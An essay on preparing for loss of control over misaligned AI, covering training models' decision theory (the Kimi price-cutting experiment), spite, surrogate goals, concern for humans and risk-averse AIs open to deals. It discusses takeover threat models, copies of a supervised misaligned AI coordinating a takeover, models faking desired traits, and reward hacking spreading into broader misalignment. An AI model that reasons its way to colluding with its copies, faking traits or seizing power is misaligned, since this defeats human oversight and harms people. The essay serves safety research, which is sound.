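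Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 and reinforced the answers that beat the group's average. Suppose 90% of answers hold the price. An answer that holds then scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 on average, while one that slashes scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Slashing scores higher whatever share of the answers hold, so training favours it, even though every answer scores 0 once they all slash.

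The reason is that this kind of training improves each answer as if the other copies' answers were fixed, much as a causal decision theorist would. The researchers cite a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that, in settings like this one, some common kinds of learning agent can settle only on policies characteristic of causal decision theory.

More surprisingly, learning to slash prices affected Kimi's philosophical opinions. The prompts never used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but after 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and only two moved the other way, a net shift of about a third of the answers that had been purely evidential. Kimi still got almost 90% of the understanding questions right, so it had not simply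 become confused.

The new opinion also depended on the wording of the question. Most users of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss decision theory, favour cooperating with a copy.

| Kimi's answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, it is irrational to cooperate with a copy | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Yes, LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour towards a copy | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

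The two questions are almost equivalent, but when the second mentioned LessWrong, Kimi's reasoning returned to the view that cooperating is rational. Training seems to have changed which arguments Kimi used first, rather than giving it a settled position.

For the fallback, developers would want the opposite shift. Rewarding copies for their joint result might achieve this, since it would favour holding the price. A commenter on the experiment expects such training to push models towards evidential or functional decision theory, but the researchers did not try it. They designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that developers will train models on such explicit dilemmas, and in more realistic training the pressure could be much weaker, although there may also be far more of it. Training aimed directly at a model's decision theory might easily override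 the effect.

### Situations that nobody can rehearse

Kimi's new attitude carried over from price cards to philosophy questions. For the fallback to work, a trained attitude would have to carry over to a superintelligent AI that humans no longer control. Such an AI would be deciding what to do with whole galaxies, perhaps after long study and many changes to its own design, whereas Kimi had nothing at stake and no way to alter itself.

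Forethought points out that developers cannot easily test how an AI behaves in a situation like that. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with further examples, may produce only a shallow fix that works in the cases developers can test. A trait is more likely to be deep-rooted if it results from a large change, such as to the model's design or the text it first learns from, and developers did not have to search for a version that passes the test.

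That suggests training several models in different ways and deploying the one with the best traits. If each method independently had a one-in-three chance of producing an AI without spite, trying five would give an 87% chance of at least one such AI. This could work only for fairly simple traits, because trying five methods wouldn't produce an AI with the whole of human values. The models might also work out what the developers were looking for and fake it. Forethought calls the plan a "hail-mary" that would always be likely to fail.

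How well existing training carries over to new situations gives some reason for optimism. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that developers have used quite basic methods to give AIs good dispositions that hold up fairly well in situations at least somewhat different from those in training. He thinks people who count AIs' strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count their good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. But he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down chances to seize power.

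The fallback is useful even if the trained disposition makes cooperation only somewhat more likely, whereas a safety measure that works most of the time may fail on the one occasion that matters.

### What reflection might do to it

An AI could keep an evidential decision theory forever and still stop cooperating once it knew itself better. Suppose a model is playing against a copy of itself, and each has the same probability of cooperating, but the model is unsure what that probability is. Its own choice is then evidence about the probability, and so about what the copy will do. With the vendors' payoffs, as in the first prisoner's dilemma, the correlation r has to be above one half. The *Kimi* post works out what this means for different beliefs:

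| The model's belief about its own rate of cooperation | r | Evidential decision theory recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Either 0% or 100%, but it does not know which | 1 | Cooperating |
| Every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 1/3 | Defecting |
| It knows the exact rate | 0 | Defecting |

In the middle row, the copy cooperates with probability 2/3 if the model does and 1/3 if it does not. In the bottom row, the model may have tested itself thousands of times, so it learns nothing new from one more choice. A superintelligent AI would be well placed to test itself this way.

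The AI could avoid the problem by following the policy it would have chosen before it learned so much. This approach is called updatelessness, but nobody has fully worked it out. Finnveden notes that under every decision theory formalised so far, an agent can end up worse off by learning more.

An AI that starts with causal decision theory (CDT) may also want to change itself. It knows that copies and predictors will respond to the kind of agent it becomes, so it has a causal reason to become one that cooperates with them. Decision theorists call the result "son-of-CDT". But changing itself has no effect on distant civilisations, so the new version would still ignore them. One commenter on the *Kimi* post expects commercial incentives to produce AIs like this, which work well together but have no interest in ECL. Another replies that training AIs to cooperate with their copies would probably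 move them towards evidential or functional decision theory, because those are the main theories the AIs already know that support cooperation.

If AIs that start with CDT end up with son-of-CDT, an AI's first decision theory could determine whether it ever takes up ECL. Good enough reasoning may instead lead all AIs to the same theory wherever they start, in which case training has no lasting effect. If that theory supports ECL, training is unnecessary and the fifth condition fails. If it doesn't, the AI will abandon what it learned in training and the fourth condition fails.

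As models become more capable, they seem to move towards evidential decision theory without much help from developers. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's own evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found the same correlation with capability as the 2024 study. If this is because any mind that understands the arguments accepts them, training would add little. For example, if 80% of misaligned AIs would adopt a suitable decision theory anyway, and training raised that to 90%, training would change the outcome in only one case out of ten.

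However, the models may have picked up their opinions from the people who wrote their training data. The *Kimi* result fits this explanation better, since a fairly small amount of training changed many of the model's answers but barely affected its understanding. If the trend is this fragile, it might be most useful to check whether other kinds of training are accidentally reversing it.

Traits that are part of an AI's goals may last longer. An AI usually has a reason to protect its goals, because if they changed, it would stop pursuing what it now wants. It would therefore have little reason to add spite to its goals, or to remove spite that was already there. Forethought considers it plausible that an AI is more likely to be spiteful if developers train it only on games in which one player's gain is another's loss. If so, whether an AI would lack spite without work aimed at preventing it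 depends partly on the rest of its training.

### Why this trait and not safety

If developers can shape what an AI will do after they lose control of it, it seems odd that they could not have used the same skill to keep control.

In Forethought's *Project Ideas*, Finnveden argues that corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to accept correction, may be unusually hard to instil because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction. An AI that wants to compute digits of pi, for example, might compute fewer of them after being corrected. An AI has no such general reason to be spiteful or to reject evidential decision theory, so developers might fail to instil corrigibility and still succeed with other traits.

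Finnveden says that being able to influence several valuable traits makes research on AI personalities more like 3 times as exciting, rather than 100 times. If he is comparing this with research that could affect only corrigibility, then corrigibility accounts for a third of the value, and the other traits, including decision theory, lack of spite and some concern for humans, account for the rest. He makes an exception for people who think corrigibility is much less likely or less desirable than the other traits.

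Carlsmith's view also weakens the case for the fallback. He thinks a corrigible AI can have quite strange motives, provided it reliably rejects opportunities to go rogue in the situations it actually meets. An AI that people could trust to run the world without correction would need almost perfect values, but he does not think developers should be trying to build one. If he is right, the skills needed to make an AI cooperate after a takeover may often be enough to prevent the takeover.

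Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic about corrigibility, which might give them more reason to want a fallback, but they also expect current training methods to give AIs a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards. Developers who could not choose an AI's drives might have just as much trouble choosing its attitude to distant civilisations. The fallback therefore makes most sense to someone who is pessimistic about corrigibility in particular but fairly optimistic about training in general.

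In emails that *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* paraphrases, Paul Christiano says it is unclear whether anyone could build an AI that does what ECL recommends without being able to align it. His "wild guess" was that building such an AI would be 20% as tractable as alignment, though he later thought that figure was too low.

### Teaching an unfinished theory

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objects to giving AIs a decision theory that humans have chosen. In a comment on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, he says that decision theory has many open problems and that researchers are solving them slowly. He thinks researchers are unlikely to finish in time to trust such a theory with a decision as important as whether to do ECL. He would prefer developers to make AIs good at philosophy, so that the AIs can solve decision theory themselves before making such decisions.

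Chi Nguyen, who works on acausal cooperation, agrees with much of this and isn't excited by the existing ideas for interventions, but notes that nobody had great ideas for aligning AI when that field began. Nguyen suggests that developers do not need a complete theory, because they could correct biases that training introduces or identify particular decisions they are confident a good theory would recommend. They could also give an AI values with diminishing returns to resources without solving any open problem in decision theory.

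Dai's advice is best suited to an AI that humans still control. Once they lose control, nobody can make the AI resolve its philosophical questions before it acts, so a trained disposition only has to be better than the one the AI would otherwise have had. Making AIs better at philosophy might also help, but a brilliant AI could still keep its original decision theory. For example, an AI that reasons correctly from causal premises arrives at son-of-CDT.

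AI may also speed up the research. Nguyen (2025), in *Chi Nguyen's Shortform*, describes a project with Oesterheld and Cooper to use language models in this research, starting with a model that evaluates critiques of philosophical arguments. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had collected 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts, on topics including decision theory, and were testing how closely models' ratings of the arguments matched experts' ratings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 on an index that combines this test with two others. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible score is about 91. But judging someone else's argument is easier than solving an unsolved problem.

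### When the change does harm

Even if all five conditions hold, the change could make things worse. Suppose many copies of a misaligned AI are working under human supervision and cannot communicate, and a takeover would succeed only if most of them joined together. A copy that reasons causally has no reason to think its choice would lead the others to join, but one that reasons evidentially may treat its own decision to join as evidence that they will too. Training that prepares an AI to cooperate with distant civilisations could therefore also help it conspire against us.

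A small increase in the risk of takeover would cancel the benefit. Suppose an aligned future is worth 100, a takeover by an uncooperative AI 0, and a takeover by a cooperative one 5.

| | Probability of takeover | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20% | 80 |
| The AI becomes cooperative and the risk stays the same | 20% | 81 |
| The AI becomes cooperative and the risk rises slightly | 21% | 80.05 |
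| The AI becomes cooperative and the risk rises a little more | 22% | 79.1 |

The researchers who trained Kimi acknowledge that causal reasoning might make some takeover strategies harder. They also warn that it could lead to "turf wars" between AIs, and that causal AIs would overlook mechanisms that may be crucial for avoiding the worst outcomes. It is therefore unclear which direction is safer. Work on acausal cooperation could also make alignment less likely by drawing researchers away from it.

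The change could also backfire by making the AI a target for threats. Distant agents have no reason to threaten an AI that ignores them, but may have one if it responds to what they might do. Forethought discusses a possible defence against threats in general, in which an AI adopts an extra goal so that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that goal instead. If bargaining then fails, the damage falls on something that matters less. Forethought lists this as a subject for experiments and is still asking when such a goal would be credible and lasting.

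An intervention's expected value is the probability of a benefit times its size, minus the probability of harm times its size. For example, a 10% chance of gaining 5 and a 2% chance of losing 20 give an expected value of 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1. If researchers could find out in advance whether the intervention would help or harm, developers could use it only when it would help, and the expected value would rise to 0.5. In this example, finding out adds 0.4, which is four times the expected value of intervening without knowing.

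## How few people work on this, and whether it must be done now

Someone has to find out whether a given change to an AI would help or harm, and very few people are trying. As of late 2026, the equivalent of roughly two to five people work full-time on acausal cooperation. Supporters of this work conclude that one more researcher would be unusually valuable and that the work can't be left for later.

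### Who does the work

Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen work together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Acausal safety*, a funding appeal on the website Manifund, they wrote that as far as they knew nobody else was working on the problem "even close to full-time". They planned to test how training affects a model's decision theory, write training data that shows good reasoning about it, and persuade AI companies to use the results.

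The appeal brought in five donations totalling $80,050, which Nguyen withdrew in 2026. The three intended the money mainly for Cooper's salary and research expenses. They had also applied to other funders, so it isn't their whole budget.

Much of their time now goes into a broader project on conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions that people can settle only by argument, such as those in philosophy. This project is also the closest thing to acausal-cooperation work at an AI company. Joe Benton and Ethan Perez of Anthropic co-wrote the index of conceptual reasoning that Cooper and colleagues published in August 2026. But the index covers AI risk and general philosophy as well as decision theory, and no part of it trains a model to cooperate.

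The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a London charity that tries to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI. Its *Team* page listed nine staff in November 2026, six of them researchers. Four of the six run experiments on language models. Anthony DiGiovanni, the sceptic about ECL, leads work on how AIs bargain, and James Faville, an outside affiliate, tries to clear up conceptual confusions about acausal interactions. In 2025, CLR wrote up its earlier internal work on an "overseer's manual" for preventing serious mistakes in acausal trade. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a fundraising target of $400,000 for 2026, but most of the planned hires were for other research.

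Lukas Finnveden, who wrote much of the practical literature on ECL, is an affiliate of Forethought. The latest article on his Forethought profile, from April 2025, is about small groups using AI to seize power. Forethought has published on ECL, but the 2026 plans in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) include deals with AIs to reduce the risk of takeover. These deals differ from ECL because people can talk to the AIs involved and check what they do.

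Oesterheld, Cooper, Nguyen, DiGiovanni and Faville add up to five people if each is counted in full. If they spend a little under half their time on acausal questions, which seems possible given their other projects, the total is equivalent to about two people working full-time.

Research on cooperation between AIs that can meet or communicate is a separate field, with its own foundation and a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Some work belongs to both fields, such as research by DiGiovanni's team on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how AIs bargain that leave every party at least as well off however the bargaining goes. For example, an AI could be given an extra goal that draws threats away from what it really values. Such a change could limit the damage from a conflict between two AIs on Earth and also help an AI that deals with distant civilisations.

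CLR has also studied whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful. Removing spite is one of the acausal-cooperation interventions, so someone could reasonably include CLR's four experimenters, which would raise the count from five people to nine. However, those researchers mostly study how models come to adopt malicious personalities, which would be worth studying even if there were no aliens.

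The number of people working on alignment depends even more on definitions. In *PSA* (June 2026), Nguyen and a co-author list only those who work directly on aligning superintelligent AI: the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered individuals and, probably, a new organisation called Sequent. A commenter objects that work on current models also teaches people how to align later ones, and puts the total at "a few hundred people". The total would be larger still if it included everyone who tests models for dangerous abilities or works on policy.

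### What the numbers imply

Suppose a field's progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it. Each doubling of the field then adds the same amount of progress, so going from 5 people to 10 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If n people achieve k × ln(n), where k reflects how important and tractable the field is, one more person adds about k/n. A little extra effort therefore does 1,000/5 = 200 times as much good in a field of 5 people as in a field of 1,000 with the same k.

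The factor falls to 60 if there are 300 alignment researchers, and to 10 if there are 50. The number of researchers under the narrow definition in *PSA* might be closer to 50.

The formula also exaggerates the value of joining a very small field. It makes the first researcher infinitely valuable, but a new field usually has several projects of about equal promise. A more cautious version is k × ln(1 + n/c), where c is the field size at which a new person adds half as much as the first did. One more person then adds about k/(n + c).

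| c | Advantage of a field of 5 over a field of 1,000 | Over a field of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the simple formula) | 200 | 60 |
| 5 | about 100 | about 31 |
| 20 | about 41 | about 13 |
| 100 | about 10 | about 4 |

Nobody has measured c for research on acausal cooperation. If twenty people could start on good projects tomorrow without getting in each other's way, the advantage is much closer to 40 than to 200.

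All these figures assume that k is the same in both fields. Under the simple formula, people do the most good when they are divided between fields in proportion to k, so 5 people on acausal cooperation and 1,000 on alignment would be the right split if k were 200 times larger for alignment. Michael Dickens, who reviewed neglected AI projects for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reasons similarly about animals. If there is a 20% chance that an AI aligned with humans would still be bad for animals, and work on that problem gets much less than 20% of AI safety funding, the problem may deserve more money.

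### Other reasons a field can be small

Funders may have considered the work and decided against it. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes a major concern among prospective donors that projects the large funders passed over aren't worthwhile. Thomas Larsen, who contributed to the Redwood team's appeal, partly explains the lack of money. He says, without giving a reason, that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, doesn't fund this type of work, which leaves a much smaller pool of donors. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does list Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among its funders in *Transparency*, but CLR also does many other things.

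Larsen thought the researchers might well make no progress, and that any progress they did make might be harmful. He gave anyway, because he thought some people should work on the subject and he trusted this team to be careful.

DiGiovanni's choices are more informative than a funder's because he knows the theory well. He has argued that ECL may not be a useful guide to action, and he leads research on bargaining that would still be useful if he were right. His choices are some evidence that k is low for the parts of the fallback that depend on ECL, but weaker evidence about removing spite or preventing rash commitments.

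It is also hard to tell good work from bad. Cooper herself rated all but 16 of the arguments her team uses to test models' judgement. For a sample of about 50 arguments, four to six people rated each one independently and then spent seven to eight hours in total discussing them. The raters agreed with each other fairly well, at least compared with how well models agreed with humans, but they had no answer key to check their ratings against.

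Most of the specialists also know each other. Nguyen is a trustee of CLR, Oesterheld advises it, and Cooper was once a research fellow there. Larsen relied on references from people he trusted in the field. If everyone in this circle shared a mistaken assumption, it could take a long time for anyone to notice, and a sixth person from the same circle might not help much.

Few people seem able to do the work, either. Oesterheld takes on trainee researchers through MATS, a mentoring programme, and expects only a small minority of potential trainees to suit projects that deal directly with acausal interactions. Training a newcomer also takes time from the people who already know the subject. If a shortage of suitable people limits the field, a donor's money will achieve less than the factor of 200 suggests, but a suitable person who joins could achieve a great deal.

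Some of the reasons so few people work on this are more mundane. In February 2025, Nguyen was looking for volunteers because the project could pay them very little, and said the three had a harder time raising money in the United States because none of them was American. These funding problems have no bearing on the quality of the work, so they don't weaken the argument from neglect.

The field may also be slightly larger than it looks. The Redwood team didn't plan to publicise its work much because the subject is so esoteric, and it shares its detailed paper on timing only on request. CLR keeps much of its research private too. Outsiders can't easily check whether an unpublished idea has already failed, so newcomers may repeat work.

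### The argument for acting now

If humans keep control of AI, they can leave most questions about acausal cooperation to successors who know more. But an intervention meant for the case where humans lose control has to be in place before the decisive AI finishes training, because nobody will be able to reshape the AI afterward.

Defenders of ECL describe two other ways to miss the opportunity. The people in charge of an aligned AI might not want it to consider ECL. Or developers might give an AI good values without preparing it to reason about distant civilisations, and it might then make a terrible mistake. Both are reasons to act early, but they don't support work on ECL as a fallback, because in both cases the AI is aligned.

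The same applies to much of what the Redwood team hopes to achieve. According to Manifund's appeal, humanity could lose all its resources by handling acausal interactions badly, even if AI is aligned, and could multiply the value it creates by handling them well. Someone who finds this convincing has a reason to fund the team, but should not count these benefits toward the value of the fallback.

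Waiting matters less if all good reasoners eventually reach the same decision theory. The team thinks they may not, because an AI that starts with causal decision theory (CDT) could get stuck with son-of-CDT. Early models that favour causal reasoning may also persuade people to favour it, and those people may then train the next models to do the same. Most people know little about decision theory and have no firm views on it, and they can consult a chatbot far more easily than an expert.

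AI companies could also deliberately bias their AIs toward causal reasoning, because copies that reason this way may be easier to control. The team thinks a company could do this safely if it restricted the training to particular AIs, but doubts that companies would take such care unless asked. Asking takes little effort, and has to happen before the company settles its training methods.

### Leaving the research to AIs

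Oesterheld also gives a reason to wait. In MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a description of his project for potential trainees, he predicts that AIs will soon do most important work, including thinking about acausal trade. If he is right, a year of human effort today may add very little to the total. Suppose five people work for four years, and AIs then do the equivalent of 10,000 researcher-years before anyone loses control of them. The humans would have contributed 20 researcher-years, or about 0.2% of the total, and the field would not be neglected over the whole period even though it looks neglected today.

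This may be compatible with the Redwood team's claim that the work cannot wait for humans with AI assistants, because the team wants those assistants to arrive sooner. AI training works best where a computer can check the answer, so models may become good at designing more powerful AIs before they become good at philosophy. Humans could then lose control before AIs had done any of the 10,000 researcher-years of work. Improving models' conceptual reasoning now could help them do that research sooner.

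According to Cooper and colleagues, the best models' scores on their index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. They loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling of the test on judging arguments in about August 2027, though a model that reaches it may still be unable to settle an open question.

Models' advice on this subject would also be hard to trust, because a fallback matters only if alignment fails, and in that case the models advising developers beforehand might be misaligned too. Humans would need to know enough about the subject to recognise bad advice, which is a reason for at least a few people to study it now.

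Better conceptual reasoning could have other downsides. Oesterheld acknowledges that many of the skills an AI needs for this research also make AI dangerous, so he wants to concentrate on skills that companies' ordinary training neglects. If those skills can't be separated from the dangerous ones, the project could shorten the time available for everything else.

### Keeping early AIs away from the subject

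Finnveden argued for keeping early AIs away from these topics because of the dangers of rash commitments and of learning too much too soon. CLR worked on the overseer's manual to prevent such mistakes, and has also described ways in which AIs would need to be wiser to avoid them.

The Redwood team has considered a policy for how AIs should respond when users ask about these topics, so that an aligned AI neither learns nor reveals harmful information. The literature on ECL is public, so it may be too late to keep models from learning the basic ideas. But developers could still discourage a model from working out in detail which civilisations exist and what they would demand.

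They could do this and still improve the model's decision theory. The team gives an everyday example, in which a chatbot considers whether it would be worse if all its copies made the same recommendation than if they all recommended something else. If a million copies recommend the same small restaurant, most people won't get a table. A model can learn from such cases that its choices are evidence about its copies' choices, without considering aliens.

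If avoidance is the right policy, the urgent task is fairly small. A few people could write the rules and explain them to AI companies, leaving most of the theory until later. But they would have to understand the theory well enough to know which questions are dangerous.

### How long the window may be

Dickens cites forecasts of a 25–75% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society radically, will arrive within five to ten years. If its arrival ends the opportunity to shape a misaligned AI, and the yearly chance of arrival is constant, then the chance of losing that opportunity ranges from about 3% a year (25% over ten years) to about 24% a year (75% over five years).

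A donor who holds back money for a year risks it losing its value. With a 3% risk, waiting is worthwhile if the money would achieve at least 3% more a year later. With a 24% risk, as on the faster forecast, it would have to achieve about 32% more. If better AI assistants doubled what a researcher could do within a year, waiting would be better even at the higher risk.

Some of this work is harder to postpone than the rest, which this calculation doesn't account for. Analysing correlations or bargaining rules may go much faster with a capable assistant. Getting a company to change how it trains a model depends on contacts and trust, which take time to build, and the company has to make the change before training ends. CLR planned to spend part of 2026 turning its ideas on bargaining into specific requests to AI companies.

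Dickens makes a similar distinction in AI policy. He thinks research works best when a field has ten or twenty years to develop and reach a consensus, and that there probably isn't that much time. The theory of ECL is at least as far from a consensus, but small experiments can produce results sooner. The Redwood team's appeal proposed an experiment much like the later one with Kimi, and researchers could repeat it on other models without first settling what distant civilisations want.

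## Comparison with other ways to improve outcomes after loss of control

Researchers who want to prepare for a loss of control have options besides acausal cooperation. They could try to keep AIs from becoming malicious, direct threats at a harmless target, make AIs care slightly about humans, or favour AIs whose existence would itself be valuable. They could also make AIs so cautious that they would rather accept a payment than attempt a takeover, although this has to work while humans are still in control.

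### Preventing malicious traits

An AI that wants only to compute digits of pi might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to make anyone suffer. A spiteful or sadistic AI might keep people alive in order to hurt them. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* warns that the result could be "significantly worse than destruction of all value". Preventing this could be worthwhile even if few misaligned AIs would be spiteful or sadistic.

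Training could produce spite by accident. Suppose developers set two AIs against each other and keep whichever scores higher. An AI that gives up 1 point to make its rival lose 3 gains 2 points relative to that rival, so this training rewards doing harm. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (CLR, 2023) suggests using less training of this kind. AIs might also learn spite from what people write about justice. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* (Nguyen, 2024) mentions that GPT-4 once recommended 6.3 billion years of solitary confinement for Hitler, though Nguyen admits the example is cherry-picked.

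CLR's researchers aren't confident that anyone can predictably influence the goals of an AI that ends up misaligned. They consider reducing spite only "moderately more likely" to do good than harm. It might do harm, for example, if rivals offered an aligned AI worse deals because they knew it would never hurt them out of spite. The researchers expect this effect to be small, and it matters less for a fallback, because we lose little when a misaligned AI gets a worse deal.

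Recent experiments show how easily training can make a model malicious. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning models on as few as 36 items from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure antisocial traits, such as psychopathy, changed how the models behaved in other tests. The changes resembled the behaviour of people with those traits. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues) reports that models trained on examples of getting high scores by cheating at harmless tasks also cheated in new ways, and some became misaligned more generally.

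These experiments show that training can change such traits, but it is probably easier to create a trait than to rule it out in an AI that may later change itself. CLR led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to do it unasked. According to CLR, Anthropic found that this prevents cheating from leading to broader misalignment.

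Malicious traits may also occur together. A commenter on CLR's post about spite cites a study of 1,261 people in which spitefulness correlated with psychopathy (0.74) and sadism (0.59). If these traits also correlate in AIs, training against one could reduce the others.

Selfishness is a milder problem, since a selfish AI harms others only when it gains from it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning among several models taught them to exploit each other and even advanced commercial models. The researchers then adapted another training method that makes models cooperate without letting others exploit them.

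### Giving threats a harmless target

Suppose an AI owns a planet full of computers, and an extortionist threatens to destroy the planet unless the AI pays. The AI could prepare by adopting a surrogate goal, such as wanting nobody to build a particular gold cube. If it cares as much about the cube as about the planet, the extortionist can threaten to build the cube instead and expect the same payment. If the AI then refuses to pay, the extortionist builds a useless cube and the planet survives.

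This works only if the AI reacts to both threats the same way. If it gave in more often to threats about the cube, it would attract more of them, and if it gave in less often, the extortionist would go back to threatening the planet. When the AI does treat both threats the same, a breakdown in bargaining also does less harm to bystanders.

The method's weakness as a fallback is that most of the benefit goes to the AI that uses it. Nguyen therefore considers it most valuable when humans control that AI. If they don't, having the AI accept other AIs' surrogate goals could still help, because some of those AIs may share our values.

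In 2025, CLR started drafting policies for AI companies on surrogate goals and similar methods. It also studied when AIs would not use these methods on their own, and when promoting the methods might undermine them. CLR worries that early AI development could rule them out, for instance if AIs commit too soon to another way of bargaining. Nguyen suggests fine-tuning today's models to have surrogate goals, then checking whether the goals survive further training and whether they make the models worse at other tasks.

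### A slight concern for humans

A misaligned AI might leave us the solar system even if it cared about humans only very slightly. Suppose this would take a billionth of its resources, and a millionth of what it cares about is humans getting what they want. It would then value sparing us a thousand times as much as the resources it gave up. This could save us even if no distant civilisation would offer anything in return for our survival.

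Developers could try to train this concern into an AI directly. Forethought also suggests treating AIs well, so that an AI that has absorbed a human sense of justice would want to treat humans well in return. William MacAskill, who co-wrote "The Evidentialist's Wager", similarly suggested in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that AI companies could ensure that AIs have a good quality of life and give them an income to spend as they like. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs whatever they want that we can easily provide. An AI that mainly wanted high scores from its developers could then get them without seizing power.

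An indifferent AI would have no use for us. The danger is that an AI might care about us but have a distorted idea of what we want, and keep us alive in conditions we would hate. Nguyen calls it a "near miss" when developers almost succeed and the outcome is worse than if they had never tried. In the simplest case, someone tells an obedient AI never to do anything humanity would approve of, when they meant "disapprove". OpenAI once made a similar mistake when it accidentally reversed a sign while fine-tuning GPT-2.

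Nguyen expects that developers would usually notice and correct such obvious misbehaviour. In a subtler case, a chief executive gives an AI five pages of instructions and writes "fewest" where she means "most". AI companies could cheaply have a language model check customers' instructions for such slips.

### Successors worth having

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano considers whether we should be glad for some AIs to take over even though they don't share our goals. The stakes of this question are much higher than those of whether an AI has a slight concern for humans. If an AI used the whole reachable universe for something a thousandth as valuable as what we would have done with it, that would be worth far more than one solar system.

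There is also a moral argument for Christiano's test, in which simulated AIs decide whether to hand power to a mind they have designed. Forethought explains that the simulated AIs would be in much the same position as we are, so the Golden Rule might imply that we should give power to those that acted generously. Someone who cares nothing for acausal cooperation could accept this reason, but not the reason that we might be in such a simulation ourselves.

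Developers could instead try to give an AI values that resemble ours. Finnveden is somewhat sceptical of this because human values are complicated, and anyone who could instil a large part of them could probably also make the AI safe.

The main weakness is that nobody knows which AIs would be good successors. An AI might have no experiences, or mostly unpleasant ones, and Dickens lists determining when digital minds are conscious among the area's extremely difficult problems. Even a happy AI might create less value than we hope. MacAskill has been developing a theory called the saturation view, on which each additional copy of the same kind of life adds less value. On that view, an AI that filled a galaxy with identical happy minds would create little more value than one that made a few.

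MacAskill also thinks the character that developers give today's AIs could set a precedent for superintelligence. If so, a handful of companies are already deciding what kind of successor we might get.

### AIs that would rather make a deal

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse, meaning that they value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. If it turned out to be misaligned, humans could pay it to reveal this or to keep working, and it might prefer the payment to a takeover attempt that could fail.

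*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives an example of how such an AI could value money. One way to write its utility from x dollars is 1 − e^(−x/100), so the first $100 is worth 0.63, the second $100 adds 0.23, and no amount is worth more than 1. If the AI has an even chance of seizing the world and gets nothing if it fails, the attempt is worth at most 0.5 to it, slightly less than a guaranteed $70.

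An AI that valued every dollar equally would be far more expensive. MacAskill estimates the world economy at about a quadrillion dollars, so a 50% chance of seizing it would be worth $500 trillion to such an AI.

| Chance that a takeover would succeed | Payment needed if the AI values every dollar equally | Payment needed if it is risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 trillion | about $70 |
| 90% | $900 trillion | about $230 |
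| 99% | $990 trillion | about $460 |
| 100% | $1,000 trillion | $1,000 trillion |

The price stays low until success is practically certain, and then becomes unaffordable. Forethought accepts that the method fails for AIs this powerful and recommends it for earlier ones. The method is therefore a way to prevent a loss of control rather than to improve what happens afterwards.

The AI also has to believe that humans will pay. It can't sue them if they don't, and MacAskill notes that it might suspect the offer is a test that its developers have already run 10,000 times. He thinks people can make a lot of progress on both problems. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes such deals as a third line of defence, after training AIs to want what their developers want and monitoring their behaviour.

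Making AIs cautious could also deprive us of a warning that they are misaligned. A critic in the comments on *Risk averse AIs* thinks people would take a failed takeover attempt much more seriously than complicated laboratory evidence from an AI that had accepted a deal. A reply on Forethought's newsletter is that an AI could sell us compelling evidence of its misalignment without doing any damage. Relying on a failed takeover attempt as a warning also means accepting the risk that the attempt succeeds.

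Early results on training models to be risk-averse are encouraging. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* did this using a written description of the desired character, without labelled examples, and the method worked about as well as others or better. It also changed other behaviour that matters for safety, so developers would need to check for side effects. The paper's illustration involves sums of up to $600, and nobody can test a model on a real choice between a payment and control of the world.

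### The options side by side

In the table, acausal-cooperation work means training an AI to favour ECL, because other parts of the acausal agenda overlap with the rival strategies.

| Strategy | Does it need a large world? | Does it need evidential decision theory? | Must the trait survive self-modification? | How sure is it to help rather than harm? | Who benefits? | Is there an early test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
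| Making an AI favour ECL | Yes | Yes, or a theory with similar advice | Yes | Unclear | Distant civilisations, perhaps humans | Dilemmas against copies |
| Preventing spite | No | No | Yes | Somewhat more likely to help | Anyone the AI could hurt | See whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful |
| Surrogate goals | No | No | Yes | Likely to help if the AI treats both kinds of threat alike | The AI and bystanders | See whether the goal survives further training |
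| Slight concern for humans | No | No | Yes | Likely to help, except in a near miss | Humans | Let models help people at a small cost to their own task |
| Valuable successors | No | Only for some arguments | Yes | Very unclear | The AI and anyone who values what it does | Hardly any |
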